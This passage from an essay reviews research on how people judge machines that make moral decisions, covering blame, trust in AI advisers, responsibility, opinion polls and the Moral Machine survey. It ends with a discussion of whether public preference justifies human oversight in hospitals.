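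But when other participants rated just one decision-maker, its success rate made no significant difference. They rated a doctor with a 75 percent success rate at 2.94 and a computer with a 95 percent success rate at 2.63, a gap that could have been due to chance. A hospital may therefore persuade few patients by publishing its robot's record alone, but many by publishing the doctors' record beside it. The direct comparison may overstate the effect, though, because it draws people's attention to the success rates.

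People also seem to accept computers more readily for tasks they already know computers do. Bigman and Gray's participants answered before chatbots became common, so people today may be less averse.

### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

People also judge robots and humans differently after a decision. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), used a dilemma in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices one person. People blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot more for doing nothing. When the robot looked humanlike, people judged it more as they judged a person.

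If the same pattern holds in hospitals, people might blame a robot nurse, but not a human one, for leaving a patient in pain while waiting for approval. The morphine case is different, however, because the drug could harm the same person it would help. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* takes a related suggestion from Laakasuo's work on forced medication, that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey an order out of respect for a patient's autonomy.

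People do not always want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it. A web survey of about 19,000 people had the same result.

None of this shows that robots deserve blame. Malle and Scheutz (2015) argued that blame gives a wrongdoer a reason to behave differently next time, so blaming a robot can change its behaviour only if it can learn from being blamed. If people blame a robot that can't learn this way, they may also pay less attention to the hospital that chose its rules.

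### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

Most of Bigman and Gray's participants accepted a machine that only gave advice, but people may still trust its advice less than a human's. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested this in four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They gave their own verdicts, then read advice from a human expert or an AI and rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

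The human and the AI gave the same advice for the same reasons, but people trusted the AI less and were less willing to rely on it in future. They would also blame someone more for following its advice. That seems to conflict with the experiment by Feier and colleagues, in which people were slightly more lenient towards those who had delegated to an algorithm. The difference may be that the tasks delegated in that experiment were logic puzzles, and it may seem more irresponsible to follow software's advice on whether to kill a baby.

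Utilitarian advice made people trust both kinds of adviser less. About 70 percent of participants favoured sacrificing one person when the death was a side effect of saving others, for example by redirecting poisonous gas into a room with fewer people. When the death was the means of saving them, as with the baby, 42 percent favoured it. Participants trusted advisers more when they agreed with them, but after the researchers allowed for this, they still trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

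According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary of the research, people expect AI to be more utilitarian and trust it less for being so. This is accurate but could suggest that people hold only machines to this standard. In the first study, utilitarian advice didn't reduce trust in the AI significantly more than it reduced trust in the human.

People can expect a robot to count lives and still not want moral advice from it, so these results need not contradict the finding that people blame robots for not sacrificing one person to save four. Families might blame a robot nurse for withholding a drug, for example, and also distrust it if it explains its choices by adding up benefits and harms.

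Participants who agreed with the AI were also less confident that they would agree with their adviser again than participants who agreed with the human. This isn't necessarily prejudice, because one good answer from a machine may be weaker evidence about its next answer than one good answer from a person.

### Someone to hold responsible

We can learn only a little from ratings about what people want from a human who stays involved. For *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, Sheir, Manzini and colleagues (2024) interviewed developers, users and others about robots that adapt their behaviour to changing conditions, such as delivery drones and swarms of small robots that store coats in a cloakroom.

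The interviewees generally thought that only humans can be morally responsible, however complex the machine. Many wanted to know who would answer for a failure. One would happily use the robotic cloakroom if the operator promised to replace any lost coat within ten days, and explained, "I'm not trusting the robots; I'm trusting the human operator of the robots." Another said that if a robot broke their hip, they wouldn't care which company had supplied the software, as long as a trusted organisation pursued the claim.

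One person thought an accident might no longer be the driver's fault once a self-driving car does enough of the driving, but didn't know how much was enough. Some developers thought companies that deploy a robot should be responsible for how they use it, provided the developers had tested it properly. One developer trusted cloakroom robots more than human attendants because robots wouldn't steal from coat pockets.

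Sheir and colleagues' 20 participants were mostly white men, and many were developers, so their views can't be taken as the public's. Still, the interviews suggest that people may care less about whether someone approves each action than about whether someone will answer for it. A hospital could take responsibility for a machine's actions without having someone approve each one. Replacing a lost coat makes up for the loss, but a patient who nearly died may think somebody should have checked beforehand.

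### Differences between uses and countries

National polls also suggest that people object most to machines making the final decision. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 71 percent opposed employers using AI to make final hiring decisions and 7 percent favoured it. When AI only reviewed applications, 41 percent were opposed and 28 percent in favour. Yet 47 percent thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 15 percent thought it would be worse. Many people therefore seem to want a human to decide even if they expect the human to be less consistent.

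Sixty percent of respondents said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. The question doesn't specify who makes the final decision, so some may have imagined a doctor checking the AI's answer, and others no doctor at all.

Many people also oppose letting machines make decisions in war. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, 61 percent of respondents opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned that survey, and the way pollsters describe such weapons can affect the answers. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans objected less when they read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops. These polls are several years old, and attitudes may have shifted as people have used AI more.

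In 2016, researchers at MIT launched the largest survey of machine morality, a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car about to crash and chose whom it should spare. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Most people everywhere preferred to save more lives, but the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia. Cars programmed to match the world average would therefore go against the preferences of many people there.

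*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) describes the survey as a gauge of public opinion on how self-driving cars should act. It is a rough gauge because visitors to the website chose to take part and many were young men. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a later experiment that closely followed the original instructions, told participants to answer from "gut instinct", but most people wouldn't want a government to set traffic rules that way. The original survey also didn't ask whether cars should make such choices at all. Bigman and Gray suggest that people in Japan might be more willing to let cars make these choices because robots are more familiar there, but they didn't test this.

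### What people say and what they do

Despite their stated aversion, people often follow machines' moral advice, as in the experiments with ChatGPT and the cadets' robot adviser, and rate it highly when they don't know its source. Recognising the machine's text may not put them off either. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that lay people could tell a language model's advice from a lawyer's but still favoured the model's.

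Some of this gap comes from asking different questions. Someone can think a computer shouldn't be in charge of parole and still find its arguments about a particular prisoner convincing. People may also have different machines in mind. A survey about "an autonomous computer program" may make them think of a robot from a film, while someone using a chatbot sees a polite, sensible answer.

Survey answers still count as evidence of what people want, even when people rely on machines in practice. If people want a human to decide but tend to follow machines without noticing, as many of those who read ChatGPT's advice did, that is a reason to protect the human's judgment.

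People's own interests can also change their answers. Bigman and Gray cite a 2016 study in which people wanted self-driving cars to save the greatest number of lives, except when they were in the car. Bigman and Gray's own participants judged decisions about strangers. A patient in severe pain might care much less than those participants did about whether a human or a robot approves her dose.

### Whether public preference justifies human oversight

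If most people want a human to have the final say, that might be evidence that human oversight leads to better decisions, or it might be a reason for oversight even if the decisions are no better.

These surveys are weak evidence of how well machines make decisions. Participants had no experience of the machines they rated, and when they judged one decision-maker at a time, a much higher success rate hardly changed their answers. The public may be right that machines make strange mistakes, but measuring machines' mistakes is a better way to find out.

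The case for respecting a preference regardless of its results is strongest when someone is choosing for herself. A patient can refuse an operation that would help her, and she can reasonably ask for a doctor even when a robot would make fewer errors. Someone answering an online survey has no such claim over another patient's treatment. It would be hard to justify letting more children die in surgery because survey respondents felt uneasy about a computer.

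Parole and war are harder cases, since no single person can choose on everyone's behalf. Citizens have some claim to decide how their government uses force and punishment, so their views carry weight even if they are poorly informed. But a majority's comfort with a human parole board wouldn't justify keeping one that treated some prisoners unfairly. And even if most people came to prefer machine judges, a defendant could still argue that she was entitled to explain herself to a person.

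The 64 people who wanted the doctor to decide with a computer's advice presumably pictured a doctor who would think about the child, not one who would approve recommendations in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. A hospital that cites public opinion as its reason for human oversight should therefore give its doctors the time and information they need to disagree with the robot.

In the morphine case, the hospital could offer each patient a standing order on admission instead of relying on national averages. Before she chooses, it could tell her how often the robot and the doctors have made mistakes.
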